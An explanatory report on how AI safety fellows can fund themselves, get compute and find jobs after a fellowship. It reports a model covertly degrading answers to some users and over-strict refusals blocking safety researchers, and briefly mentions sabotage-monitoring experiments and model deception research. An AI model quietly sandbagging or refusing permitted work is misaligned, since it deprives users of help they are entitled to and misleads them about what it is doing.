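John Wentworth gave one of the most enthusiastic accounts of life on grants in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), where he called independent research "an awesome job". He was 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year and chose his own research agenda. Each grant application took him about a day to write, and he usually heard back in about a month. He published most of his work on LessWrong and avoided the parts of academic life he disliked.

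Wentworth's income would cover the Fresno budget today but not quite the Berkeley one. Reaching that income also took time and savings. He left his job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things, and won his first grant in late 2019. He thought someone with his background who already knew what they wanted to do could manage it in a few months. That background was considerable. Although he had never been to graduate school, he had taken undergraduate courses that resembled a PhD programme.

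Wentworth was also writing when money was unusually easy to get. The LTFF was complaining that it had too few good projects to fund, and he guessed that it funded a large majority of applicants who could clearly explain the field's main problems and how they would solve them. FTX collapsed in 2022 and applications rose afterwards, so his account is a poor guide to a newcomer's chances now, though it still shows what the work can be like when the grants keep coming.

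Richard Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes a very different experience. He spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher from Kagoshima, in southern Japan, and supported himself with part-time work for part of this period. The researcher Paul Christiano funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn then applied to the LTFF and another fund, but both rejected him. He knew of no other promising source of money, and no alignment organisation that would hire him to work remotely.

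Möhn had settled on $5,000 a month. He noted that this sounds like a lot to a student but not to a software developer, and that it has to cover a freelancer's social insurance, bookkeeping time, and periods without work. Being short of money also made him miss chances to get more. AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, accepted him for its 2020 event in Toronto and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find funding to support himself from March to May.

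Möhn called funding the main requirement because it made everything else possible, but he also thought his results hadn't been good enough to persuade Christiano to continue. He had too little training in mathematics and machine learning, had moved between unrelated projects, and had spent part of his funded time dawdling. Few people could vouch for him because he lived far from other researchers, and for family reasons he didn't want to move. A researcher who moves somewhere cheap to make a grant last longer may have the same trouble finding references.

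Möhn decided to return to software, where he could at least tell when something worked. He planned to find ordinary development work or build a small business, so his case fits poorly with the view that lack of money sends people to frontier companies. By early 2021 he was back in the field, coordinating applications for AI Safety Camp, and he has since worked with Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor for other people's projects.

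*Understanding Trust project update* is a more recent account by a researcher who received funding for 2025 through Manifund. It describes the researcher's work but not their finances. That spring, the researcher ran an AI Safety Camp project with four mentees, two of whom became co-authors of a paper. The group kept meeting weekly after the programme ended. The researcher recorded most of the meetings, hoping to publish videos about the research, but admitted to being bad at that part of the work. Manifund had to prompt the researcher to write the update, which suggests that the grant left plenty of freedom.

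Researchers still face funding gaps. Manifund's records for April 2026 include grants of $100,000 and $50,000 to Lyptus Research, both labelled "bridge funding", which is money that keeps a project going until its next major grant. Lyptus is an organisation, and a lone researcher may find it harder to get bridge funding.

### What short grants do to research

If a funding decision takes three months, a researcher on a six-month grant has to apply for the next one halfway through, with three months' work for the funder to judge. On a twelve-month grant they would have nine months' work to show, three times as much for a grant twice as long.

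Having to keep applying for grants gives researchers a reason to choose projects that produce something quickly. Suppose one researcher tests an existing method for monitoring AI models on a new task, while another tries to work out why such methods are likely to fail on much more capable models. After three months, the first probably has a graph and a draft paper. The second may have discarded four bad ideas, which could be valuable progress, but an evaluator would find it hard to distinguish from no progress.

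*The Field of AI Alignment* similarly argues that selection across the field favours people who do easy things, whether or not those are the right things to work on. It accepts that the easy things might turn out to be right, in which case short grants would do less harm. Short grants may also discourage some bad habits. Möhn came to regret moving between areas, and a funder who wanted to see steady progress might have advised against it.

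Short grants are one reason researchers choose quick projects, and expecting human-level AI soon is another. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many safety researchers have this expectation and are reluctant to spend months on a paper. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expected human-level AI within two years might feel there was no time to stand around writing. A researcher with that view would choose fast projects even with five years of guaranteed pay. Longer grants would change the work only of people who want to do slower projects but can't afford to.

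There is also a good case for making the first grant short. Few people know whether they will enjoy independent research, or be good at it, until they have tried it full time. A six-month grant lets someone find out without committing to a PhD, and they can usually return to their old work if it goes badly. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* argues that the field needs funders who will assess early-stage researchers outside major institutions and help people change careers when standard programmes don't suit them. Small grants let a funder take a chance on more of these people.

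With $300,000, a funder could pay one researcher on the Berkeley budget for almost three years, or give eight people $37,000 each for six months. Suppose one applicant in five would turn out to be excellent, and nobody can tell which in advance. The funder has a 20% chance of finding someone excellent by backing one person, and an 83% chance of finding at least one by backing eight. But the eight grants leave only $4,000, so anyone who does well will need new money to continue.

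## Getting compute and model access outside a company

The Berkeley and Fresno budgets cover only living expenses, not the cost of experiments. Most alignment experiments need computing power (compute), which researchers get by renting graphics processors (GPUs) or buying credits for a company's models. Fellows who left the autumn 2026 MATS cohort without an extension now have to find their own compute.

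### What outsiders lack

An outsider with money can rent a GPU or open an account with an AI company in a few minutes, but cannot buy access to the internals of the strongest models. Researchers study a model's weights (the billions of numbers it consists of) and activations (the intermediate values it produces as it processes text) to work out how it reached an answer. Frontier companies keep both private for their best models, along with most details of training. Outsiders can usually only send text to these models and read the replies.

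Outsiders are also short of engineers. *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?* observed that researchers at safety groups outside industry spend many hours managing small numbers of servers. It proposed a separate organisation that would run the machines for academic and independent alignment researchers and pay its engineers better than universities can. Universities are short of engineers too. An expert quoted in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) said GPU clusters were not enough "unless there is somebody that knows how to use them properly", and industry often poaches the people who do. Independent researchers usually have to do their own engineering, although AI models can now do some of it.

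How much compute and model access matter depends on the research. Someone who proves theorems about learning agents needs almost no compute, though they may want a strong model to help with the mathematics. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, need weights and activations, but they can do a lot with small open-weight models, which anyone can download. People who test how models behave, or whether one model can monitor another, have to send many requests to good models but often don't need their weights or activations.

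Training costs more. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further, is cheap if the model is small. But reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and learns from its scores, can occupy a whole server for days.

### What typical experiments cost

On 28 November 2026, an H100, a common GPU for AI research, rented for $2.95 an hour and the newer B200 for $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Smaller cards are cheaper. One rental company's October price for an L40S, which has enough memory for a model with several billion parameters, was $0.97 an hour, according to Mills' *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (2026).

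The table uses these prices to estimate the cost of five projects. The numbers of runs and hours are assumptions about what a modest project might need.

| Project | Sum | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability on a small open model | 500 hours × 1 L40S × $0.97 | $485 |
| Fine-tuning a medium-sized open model | 30 runs × 10 H100-hours × $2.95 | $885 |
| Testing a monitor on a company's model | 2,000 runs × $1.375 | $2,750 |
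| Reinforcement learning on a medium-sized open model | 20 runs × 8 H100s × 48 hours × $2.95 | $22,656 |
| Reinforcement learning on a very large open model | 10 runs × 16 B200s × 48 hours × $9.52 | $73,114 |

The monitoring project resembles the hypothetical fellow's current one. An AI agent attempts 500 programming tasks under four conditions, in some of which it tries to sabotage the software, and a second model checks its work for sabotage. Companies charge by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. This example assumes they charge $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, so in one attempt it might read 200,000 tokens and write 10,000, which would cost $1.25. The monitor then reads a 20,000-token record and writes 1,000 tokens, which adds 12.5 cents.

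Projects rarely work the first time, and if the fellow found mistakes and had to repeat the whole experiment twice, they would spend $8,250. GPU prices also change quickly. The price of the H200, which is more powerful than the H100, rose 14.7% in the last week of November. Someone renting a few GPUs on demand may pay more than the H100 price in the table. EconoTimes's *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of completed rentals, which gives more weight to large customers, with the median advertised price of $3.53 an hour. At that advertised price, the medium-sized reinforcement learning project would cost about $27,100.

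For the three cheaper projects, the researcher's living costs far exceed the cost of compute. The hypothetical fellow needs at least $18,000 to live on for six months, and the interpretability project costs less than five days of those living expenses. The largest project costs four times as much as the full six months. A fellow who wants to do that kind of work needs a funder willing to pay far more for compute than for the fellow's living expenses.

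### Compute during a fellowship

MATS gave each fellow $12,000 for compute in summer 2026, enough to run the monitoring experiment four times. In the autumn it offered $8,000 a month, or about $20,000 over 10 weeks if a month again means four weeks. For the cohort starting in January, it offers fellows on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month, or $48,000 for the whole programme, and those on non-technical tracks up to half that.

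The maximum has therefore quadrupled in three cohorts. This lets fellows attempt more ambitious experiments, but it may encourage them to start projects they can't afford to continue after the fellowship. A fellow who builds a project around $16,000 a month of compute would use up the LTFF's average grant of $37,000 in ten weeks, even without spending any of it on rent.

The companies' own fellowships are similarly generous with compute but don't necessarily give fellows access to internal systems. The grant-search service Granted puts the compute budget of Anthropic's four-month fellowship at roughly $60,000, or $15,000 a month. OpenAI's current safety fellowship, which ends in February 2027, provides credits but restricts access to the company's internal systems, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Funds New AI Safety Program & Talent Pipeline*.

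### Where to get compute afterwards

Fellows can ask for compute in the same grant application as their stipend, but then they wait as long for it as for the rest of the grant. Several programmes offer compute separately.

Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes free credits for alignment and safety researchers, usually worth $1,000. Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month, so the next review is on 7 December. It sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and doesn't reply to the people it turns down. The credits work only on standard public models and don't cover fine-tuning.

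According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, OpenAI also offers up to $1,000 in credits, but applicants must belong to a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research. Someone who has just left a fellowship and works alone would probably not qualify. OpenAI reviews applications every March, June, September and December, and successful applicants wait another four to six weeks for the credits. The credits expire after a year, and researchers can't take them to a new institution.

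Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that publishes the weights of its Inkling models, offers much more. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), it invited proposals for up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning open-weight models. The company runs the GPUs, so Tinker also helps researchers who have no engineer. In *Safety Research Grants*, it asked for a one-page summary by 25 September and promised a review within a week of that deadline. Fellows in the autumn cohort would have had to apply at least three days before their programme began. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* describes smaller grants, starting at $5,000, with no fixed deadline and a reply within about a week.

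Foresight Institute grants typically range from $30,000 to $100,000, and grantees can also use its private computers. The review takes about three months, so people who met the October deadline should hear around the end of January. Foresight favours projects that use AI as their main tool, in areas such as local computing, AI insurance and nanotechnology, so a fellow's existing alignment project may not fit.

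BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, has made 77 rapid grants for small experiments, worth just over $50,000 in total, or about $650 each. Most paid for compute and credits, and most went to people who had taken or helped teach its courses. A typical grant would cover the interpretability project in the table.

| Programme | Amount | Who can apply | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic credits | Usually $1,000 | Safety researchers in countries where Claude is available | Monthly review |
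| OpenAI credits | Up to $1,000 | Members of research organisations | Quarterly review, then 4–6 weeks |
| Thinking Machines Lab safety grants | Up to $50,000 | Adults, with or without an organisation; closed in September | 1 week, then up to 30 days for the credits |
| Thinking Machines Lab research grants | From $5,000 | Researchers who use Tinker | About 1 week |
| Foresight Institute hubs | Usually $30,000–100,000, plus compute | Individuals and organisations; closed in October | About 3 months |
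| BlueDot Impact rapid grants | Usually a few hundred dollars | Mostly its course participants and facilitators | Short |

The US government also provides compute. Granted's *$195 Billion in One Month* explains that the National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot with 14 partner agencies in January 2024, and that it gives researchers computing time, data and models. NAIRR is mainly for people at American institutions, so an independent researcher would usually need a collaborator at one.

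In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that give researchers access to AI, including NAIRR and several run by Anthropic and OpenAI. Five of them accepted only certain types of institution. Independent researchers who obtain credits can use them without anyone's permission, while those at an institution may have to wait for approval. Lavinda won a 25-seat Claude workspace for a research group at an American university whose rules required staff to consult the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Eighteen days after asking for permission, Lavinda had received only an automatic ticket.

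The hypothetical fellow could apply for Anthropic credits and a Tinker research grant in the first week after the fellowship. If both applications succeeded, they would have about $6,000 of credits by mid-December, less than a third of what MATS gave them for the autumn. At the prices above, the Anthropic credits would pay for just over a third of one monitoring experiment. The Tinker credits would be useful only if the fellow moved part of the project to an open-weight model.

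### Conditions and withdrawals

A company can revoke free access after granting it. Anthropic and OpenAI both require researchers to follow their ordinary usage policies, which is difficult when the research involves getting a model to misbehave. Anthropic's enforcement team acts against accounts whose prompts break the rules too often, even if the account holder is doing safety research. OpenAI tells researchers who believe it suspended them by mistake to appeal. A researcher who depends on one company's model may be unable to finish an experiment while waiting for a decision.

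Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) allows the company to end a grant if the recipient breaks any of its terms. Recipients own their research and the company encourages them to publish it, but they need its written approval before publishing work that uses the company's materials or refers to the company. This would include embarrassing findings about its models.

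Paying customers can lose access as well. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it gave worse answers to some users who asked for help with training frontier models, without telling them. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Anthropic soon began openly transferring these users to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The filters were still strict enough that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a transfer.

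Fable 5 then went offline for a time. Anthropic brought it back with a new filter after Amazon reported a way around the old ones. An outside researcher partway through experiments on Fable 5 would have had to stop, and might have got different results once it returned. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a researcher who has already downloaded it, so open models are attractive for long projects even when a closed model is better.

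### How large the gap is

Universities have far less compute than companies. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. The medium-sized reinforcement learning project would take 80 days on four H100s, provided they had enough memory for the job. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, noted that Meta announced plans to buy 350,000 H100s in the same week that Princeton announced it would buy 300.

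But when CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers some years ago, more of them named talent as a limit on their projects than named compute. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers. *Resource Democratization* reports the same pattern from more than 500 responses.

The survey's organisers suggested to AIhub that academics with little compute had already moved into subfields that didn't need much. If so, the survey measured how well people had adapted and is weak evidence of what they would study if they could choose freely. A fellow who leaves MATS with a half-finished training project hasn't adapted yet. They may have to drop it for a project that needs less compute, and a year later they might truthfully report in a survey that compute isn't limiting their research.

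*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors. Papers that used more compute tended to get more citations, but compute use wasn't strongly related to whether the researchers worked in universities or industry. The extra citations could reflect better experiments, or well-known groups could find it easier to get both GPUs and readers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion about the benefit of compute, based on papers from leading language-processing conferences.

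These studies cover academic and industry researchers in general. Independent alignment researchers often lack even the four shared GPUs, but they can choose theory or small-model work, where a few thousand dollars pays for a lot of research.

### Whether outsiders can still do good work

Anthropic's fellowship provides some of the best evidence that researchers can complete publishable safety projects without access to the internals of a frontier company's models. Anthropic expects its fellows to use mainly outside tools, such as open-source models and public interfaces, and over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers. These fellows had Anthropic mentors and large compute budgets, so someone working alone couldn't expect the same success rate.

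Open-weight models also allow some experiments that are difficult or impossible on closed ones. Thinking Machines Lab's list of promising safety projects includes training safeguards that survive later fine-tuning and finding out when training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in general. Researchers could also fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards and measure what harm it could then do. All of these experiments require changing the weights, which researchers can do on an open model without asking anyone. Thinking Machines Lab sells fine-tuning, so it has a commercial reason to recommend these projects, but the scientific case for them doesn't depend on its service.

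Independent researchers who rely on public models may be using much weaker ones than company employees have. *Model access for third-parties* (Nardo, 2026) warns that companies may use their best models internally for months before releasing them, or never release them. Nardo expects public models to trail internal ones by three to six months. That delay does little harm while progress is slow. But in a forecast that Nardo uses for illustration, the best internal model in February 2029 makes software research 84 times as fast, while one from six months earlier makes it only 3.3 times as fast. Nardo thinks these figures probably overstate the disadvantage for outsiders, whose work differs from software research.

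The forecast may be badly wrong, but the argument matters even for theorists, who need almost no compute for experiments. A theorist without access to the best model could fall behind a company employee who uses it as an excellent mathematical assistant. A bigger compute grant wouldn't help if the company refused to sell access to the model.

Several outside safety researchers said that refusals were blocking their work. They were replying to Nardo, who was less worried about safeguards, having seen no such complaints. One wrote that cybersecurity filters had become "a huge issue" for their research on controlling AI systems. Another, who did conceptual and strategic research, said Fable had blocked their work fairly often in about five days of use. These few reports come from people with a reason to reply, so they can't show how common the problem is.

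Companies can make exceptions to their restrictions on model use. Outside organisations can apply to OpenAI and Anthropic for fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, but one person in the discussion knew of no similar scheme for AI research. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert argued that Anthropic should have created one for academics and nonprofit workers. OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards for testing before release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for companies to give outside evaluators versions with minimal safeguards, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes standard levels of access to match the code. Evaluation organisations benefit most from these arrangements, and a former fellow with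 one poster is unlikely to get the same terms.

Researchers can answer some questions only with inside access. They need a company's next model to test whether it has learned to deceive its supervisors, and saved copies from different stages of training to find out when the deception began. An outsider could train a small open model to deceive and study how that happened, which might reveal a mechanism that larger models share. But they would still have to guess whether the company's model worked the same way.

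Most new alumni don't have to work on these questions. The hypothetical fellow can test monitors on public models for a few thousand dollars, and someone doing interpretability on small models can start with much less. For them, lack of compute is a weak reason to join a frontier company unless stricter safeguards begin to block the work. The case for joining is much stronger for someone who wants to study unreleased models or run large training experiments. *Third-party model access* (Nardo, 2026) lists joining a lab among the things outsiders might do if companies don't give them comparable access.

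Anthropic's employees can ask the company to exempt close collaborators from parts of its usage policy, so a former fellow who still works with a mentor there might be able to continue research that would get someone else's account suspended.

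## Finding a salaried post outside the frontier companies

A salaried post would give a former fellow a steady income, insurance, compute, and colleagues who could vouch for their work. But nonprofits, government institutes, universities and start-ups together advertise far fewer junior posts than there are people finishing fellowships.

### Who is hiring

About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in September 2025, around 620 of them in technical research. Of those 620, about 530 worked outside the safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. These rough figures leave out many academics and Chinese groups, and include only 15 people at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. *Research Scientist*, a FAR.AI job advertisement, gives a staff of more than 40, although some of them run events and office space.

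The careers charity 80,000 Hours keeps a list of open roles by employer. In November 2026 it showed 17 at FAR.AI, 11 at Apollo Research, 6 at Palisade Research and 5 at Redwood Research. Together these four had 39 open roles, as many as Anthropic alone had in safety, policy and security. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had 28 each. The independent groups' totals include operations roles as well as research roles.

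Some of these jobs pay very well. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says in *Careers* that its base salaries are competitive with those at the top AI companies. *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* lists a salary range for an engineer who runs these tests that starts at $286,000 a year, nearly three times the grant in the Berkeley budget. METR wants strong software engineers who work quickly. METR (2026) required at least eight years' experience for another job, managing its cloud computing.

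The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on mathematical approaches to alignment, has only five permanent staff. ARC says in *Researcher (expression of interest)* that it will consider people with no research record, though most successful candidates have a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science. Someone without a record would normally start as a visiting researcher for one to three months, and ARC expects to offer about half of its visitors a full-time job. ARC and METR can both sponsor H-1B visas outside the annual cap, which could help a foreign fellow who wants to stay in the United States.

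The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) hires on a larger scale but in bursts. In March 2026 it listed no open technical roles, but by June it was recruiting for a team that studies whether models hide their reasoning. AISI's salary bands run from £65,000 to £145,000, and its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* gives the likely pay for this job as £85,000–95,000. AISI would also contribute about £12,800 a year to the employee's pension. It wants a record of good work and, from scientists, hands-on research with language models. Training at MATS or a similar programme is useful but not required. Some AISI jobs need security vetting, which usually means at least two years' recent residence in Britain.

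University pay is much lower. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is a reasonable comparison, though the posts in the table aren't in alignment. Start-ups can pay more. In September, the *Opportunities Board* listed a London job for a founding technical employee to work on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check.

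| Employer | Open posts, November 2026 | Pay a year | Contract | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No count listed | $286,000–503,000 | Employee, no end date given | Strong software engineering |
| FAR.AI | 17 | $120,000–190,000 for scientists | Employee, or contractor in some countries | PhD or several years' research |
| ARC | No count listed | $150,000–400,000 | 1–3 months at first for most newcomers | Usually strong theory |
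| AISI | No count listed | £65,000–145,000 | Permanent in a 2025 advertisement | Good earlier work and research experience with language models |
| Alan Turing Institute | 8, in all subjects | £46,415–52,494 for a research associate | Fixed term | Varies by project |
| London start-up | 1, closed in September | £100,000–290,000 | Full time | Ability to run technical work from start to finish |

FAR.AI also hires research engineers at salaries from $100,000 (*Research Engineer*). It selects scientists through a 72-minute programming test, two interviews and a paid trial of up to a week. METR's trials usually last about two days. A fellow who reaches the last stage at several organisations may therefore spend a few weeks on applications, although these employers generally pay for trials.

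### How many openings there are for beginners

Fellows have already passed a highly competitive selection. About 2,200 people applied for the 120 places in MATS's summer 2026 cohort. If all three of its yearly cohorts are that size, MATS alone will produce 360 fellows a year. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000–2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026.

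Nobody publishes a yearly count of junior openings, but job advertisements allow a crude estimate. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), Zurek analysed three years of AI safety and security roles from the 80,000 Hours job board. Of these, 1,571 called for research skills, including 239 at large AI companies. The remaining 1,332 average about 444 a year.

*AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers 69 roles that eight AI safety organisations had open in June 2026. Only 6% were open to early-career applicants, meaning the title included a word such as "junior" or "intern", or the employer asked for no more than two years' experience. Another 46% had explicitly senior titles, and most of the rest gave no sign either way.

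| Roles a fellow could realistically get | Openings a year | Fellows finishing per opening |
|---|---|---|
| Only those marked as early-career (6%) | 27 | 74–93 |
| Those, plus every role without a senior title (54%) | 240 | 8–10 |

The range is wide, and the true number could lie outside it. The 6% figure represents four jobs in a sample of 69, so one more or one fewer would change the lower estimate by about six openings a year. The calculation assumes that research jobs have the same mix of seniority as other jobs, and that employers hire one person per advertisement. It also counts research on policy and security, which many alignment fellows couldn't do. The upper estimate also looks too high because the technical workforce was growing by about 21% a year, which would add only about 110 posts outside the frontier companies, across all levels of seniority, plus any vacancies left by people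 leaving.

However, the lower estimate can't be a fellow's real chance of getting a job. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Clay found in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* that most of the alumni working in AI safety were at nonprofits, though he assembled the data quickly and partly with AI tools. MATS is unusually selective, and its 80% includes jobs at the frontier companies. Even so, many alumni must be getting jobs that employers never marked as junior or never advertised.

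Employers seem to fill many jobs privately, but this may help experienced people most. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (80,000 Hours, 2025) reports few entry-level vacancies and says employers often tell the charity they would love to hire people with many years' experience, for roles they may never advertise.

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) is more encouraging. Several of the 38 leaders surveyed thought that one to three years of relevant experience, plus a short course or a fellowship, could be enough to get hired, except in technical research. Most alignment fellows want to do technical research.

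A fellow willing to give up research might do better in operations or running programmes. Zurek describes these jobs as among the hardest to fill, especially at senior level, because they often require both professional experience and a good understanding of the field. Some attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's expectations. A former fellow would at least understand the field.

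### Why organisations want people who need little supervision

The fullest explanation for the shortage of junior jobs comes from interviews John Teichman of MATS conducted in late 2025. The 23 interviewees worked at AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety organisations, think tanks, government bodies and foundations.

The shortage of supervisors that Teichman found limits hiring even at organisations with money to spend, because each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well. Employers therefore look for people who can set their own research direction and contribute from the start. Some larger organisations instead had room for more staff but couldn't get internal approval to hire them.

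An employer short of supervisors can't easily correct a hiring mistake, so it wants good evidence about candidates before hiring. The interviewees gave more weight to having worked with a candidate themselves, or to a strong recommendation from a researcher whose judgement they trusted, than to interviews, qualifications or even publications. Ordinary academic references helped little because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

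Fellowships lead to jobs partly because they let a mentor watch someone work for three months. But several organisations thought three months was often too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently or only did well under close supervision. Some wanted longer assessments. Others proposed four-week trials, which would let them try out four or five times as many people but would produce less research.

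Teichman also passed on a suggestion that every fellow should leave with a structured assessment from their mentor of qualities such as research judgement, speed, communication and independence. The hypothetical fellow could ask for one now, while the mentor still remembers the details. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 21 people said a mentor's reference had helped them, while 32 credited better research or technical skills. Successful alumni were probably more likely to reply, and respondents may not know why an employer chose them.

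AI tools are making it harder for junior staff to be useful. Interviewees at some frontier companies said their working methods had "completely changed" in three years, as AI agents began to build whole features of a program. Experienced engineers got more from these agents because they could recognise badly designed code and ask for something better. Junior engineers often accepted the bad code, and someone later had to rewrite it. The organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

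Demand is currently strongest for people who can run experiments quickly within an existing research programme. Most of the technical organisations expected people who could invent new programmes to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the experiments. That shift would not favour someone who has just spent three months running experiments on a mentor's idea. Job requirements already reflect the change. In June 2026, AISI required candidates for its transparency team to be able to build and supervise AI agents.

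Frontier companies aren't an easy alternative for beginners either. Their safety researchers develop and test new methods, while other staff build those methods into products without making the model worse at following instructions or writing code. The product work usually requires years of software engineering experience, and companies fill many of these jobs with engineers they already employ. Failing to find a job elsewhere can push a fellow into a frontier company only if the company wants to hire them.

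Teichman reported impressions from interviews and didn't count how many people held each view. He spoke to fewer people in policy than in technical research. MATS also had an interest in the results, since the recommendations were for training programmes and it was asking for donations at the time. When a reader asked how well an earlier MATS report from 2024 had predicted hiring needs, Teichman said that MATS hadn't formally checked.

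But another training organisation, BlueDot, heard much the same. In its *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, employers' main difficulty was finding people who cared about AI risk and could lead work independently. These employers each had fewer than 50 staff, and BlueDot says they couldn't match the salaries at large technology companies, though METR's pay shows that at least one nonprofit can.

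### Why more money isn't enough

Suppose a nonprofit has four senior researchers who can each supervise two juniors well, so it can employ eight juniors. A donor who doubles its budget could pay for eight more, but each senior would then have four people to supervise and little time for their own research. The nonprofit could hire seniors from another safety organisation, but that organisation would then have to take fewer juniors.

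New supervisors also take time to train. Suppose ten seniors supervise 20 juniors, and after three years half of the juniors can supervise others and the rest leave. The group would then have 20 seniors, a growth rate of about 26% a year. More money wouldn't speed this up much, because the juniors would still need the three years.

A MATS mentor can spend as little as an hour a week with each fellow, whereas a junior employee may need close guidance from a senior researcher for years. Fellowships can therefore expand much faster than the organisations that might employ their alumni, and their growth may even increase competition for those jobs.

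With more money, nonprofits could still offer high salaries like METR's to attract experienced researchers from the frontier companies or from outside the field. They could also hire more research managers, who, as Zurek points out, don't have to be great researchers themselves. But research managers are hard to find too, and someone still has to judge whether junior researchers' work is good.

### What to do without a job offer

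Fellows who can't find a salaried post can stay in the field in several ways. More than a tenth of alumni do a second fellowship, which gives them another mentor, another referee and a few more months of compute, usually in exchange for working on someone else's project. Applying can take a long time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) records 22 hours spent on one unsuccessful MATS application, including 13 on questions from particular mentors and three on a work test. Five such applications would take almost three working weeks, though applicants can reuse some of their answers.

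Timing is a bigger problem for the hypothetical fellow. Larkin lists the next LASR Labs cohort as starting in June 2027, four months after the fellow's savings run out. The Anthropic fellowship accepts only about 1.6% of its more than 2,000 applicants.

A doctorate provides supervision and would help the fellow meet FAR.AI's requirements for a scientist. Supervisors have good reason to help their students, since their own reputations depend partly on how the students do. A doctorate takes three or four years in Britain and often five or more in the United States. Students also need to publish, and they may struggle to find a supervisor who will support exploratory alignment research that could produce nothing for a long time. American programmes typically take applications in December for the following autumn, so the fellow would still have to cover about nine months of living expenses before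 starting. Someone who expects human-level AI before 2030 may think a doctorate would finish too late to be worth starting.

Part-time work leaves fellows free to choose their own research. A fellow who freelances as a programmer at $50 an hour and sets aside a quarter for tax would need to work about 18 hours a week to cover $3,000 a month, leaving 22 hours of a 40-hour week for research. At that pace, six months of full-time research would take about eleven months. The fellow would have no supervisor and fewer chances to earn a reference, and a foreign fellow's visa might not allow the work at all. Part-time jobs within the field would be better, but there are few, though ARC will discuss part-time arrangements in some circumstances.

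About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an organisation. Founders can choose what to work on, but they also have to raise money, hire people and keep accounts, which takes time away from research. Incubators such as Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab help new founders, but Zurek warns that getting into one or raising money usually requires credibility, which people generally earn through the same selective research programmes. Zurek found no solid data but guesses that at most a few dozen AI safety organisations start each year and that perhaps only a few have much effect.

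The MATS Residency, which is for experienced researchers, also has a track for founders. According to MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation*, successful applicants must submit a 90-day plan that includes conditions for stopping or changing direction. Applications next open in March 2027. MATS suggests that people who mainly need money or compute apply for a grant instead.

### How secure a salaried post is

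A nonprofit job with no end date lasts only as long as the nonprofit can pay for it. Many nonprofits raise money for a year or two at a time, so their staff face some of the same uncertainty as independent researchers. At the end of Teichman's study, MATS thanked Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy for donations without which it couldn't have run its next programmes or kept staff who were essential to the study.

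Dependence on one donor makes this worse. Zurek thinks Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. If it changed its priorities, several nonprofits could cut jobs at once, and their former employees would compete for the few posts left.

Organisations can also change direction or merge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which once paid half of Vanessa Kosoy's stipend, now focuses on policy and communications. Timaeus and Simplex, research groups that MATS fellows helped found, have become part of the larger organisations Resolution and Astera. A merger can make researchers more secure if the new employer has more money, but it may leave them less free to choose their work.

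Government jobs depend on public budgets rather than donors, and contracts at the AI Security Institute (AISI) seem to have become longer. In 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it advertised a post lasting 12 to 24 months. By December 2025, it was advertising a permanent post, *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards*. The Alan Turing Institute was still advertising a two-year post in June 2026, with no promise of work afterwards.

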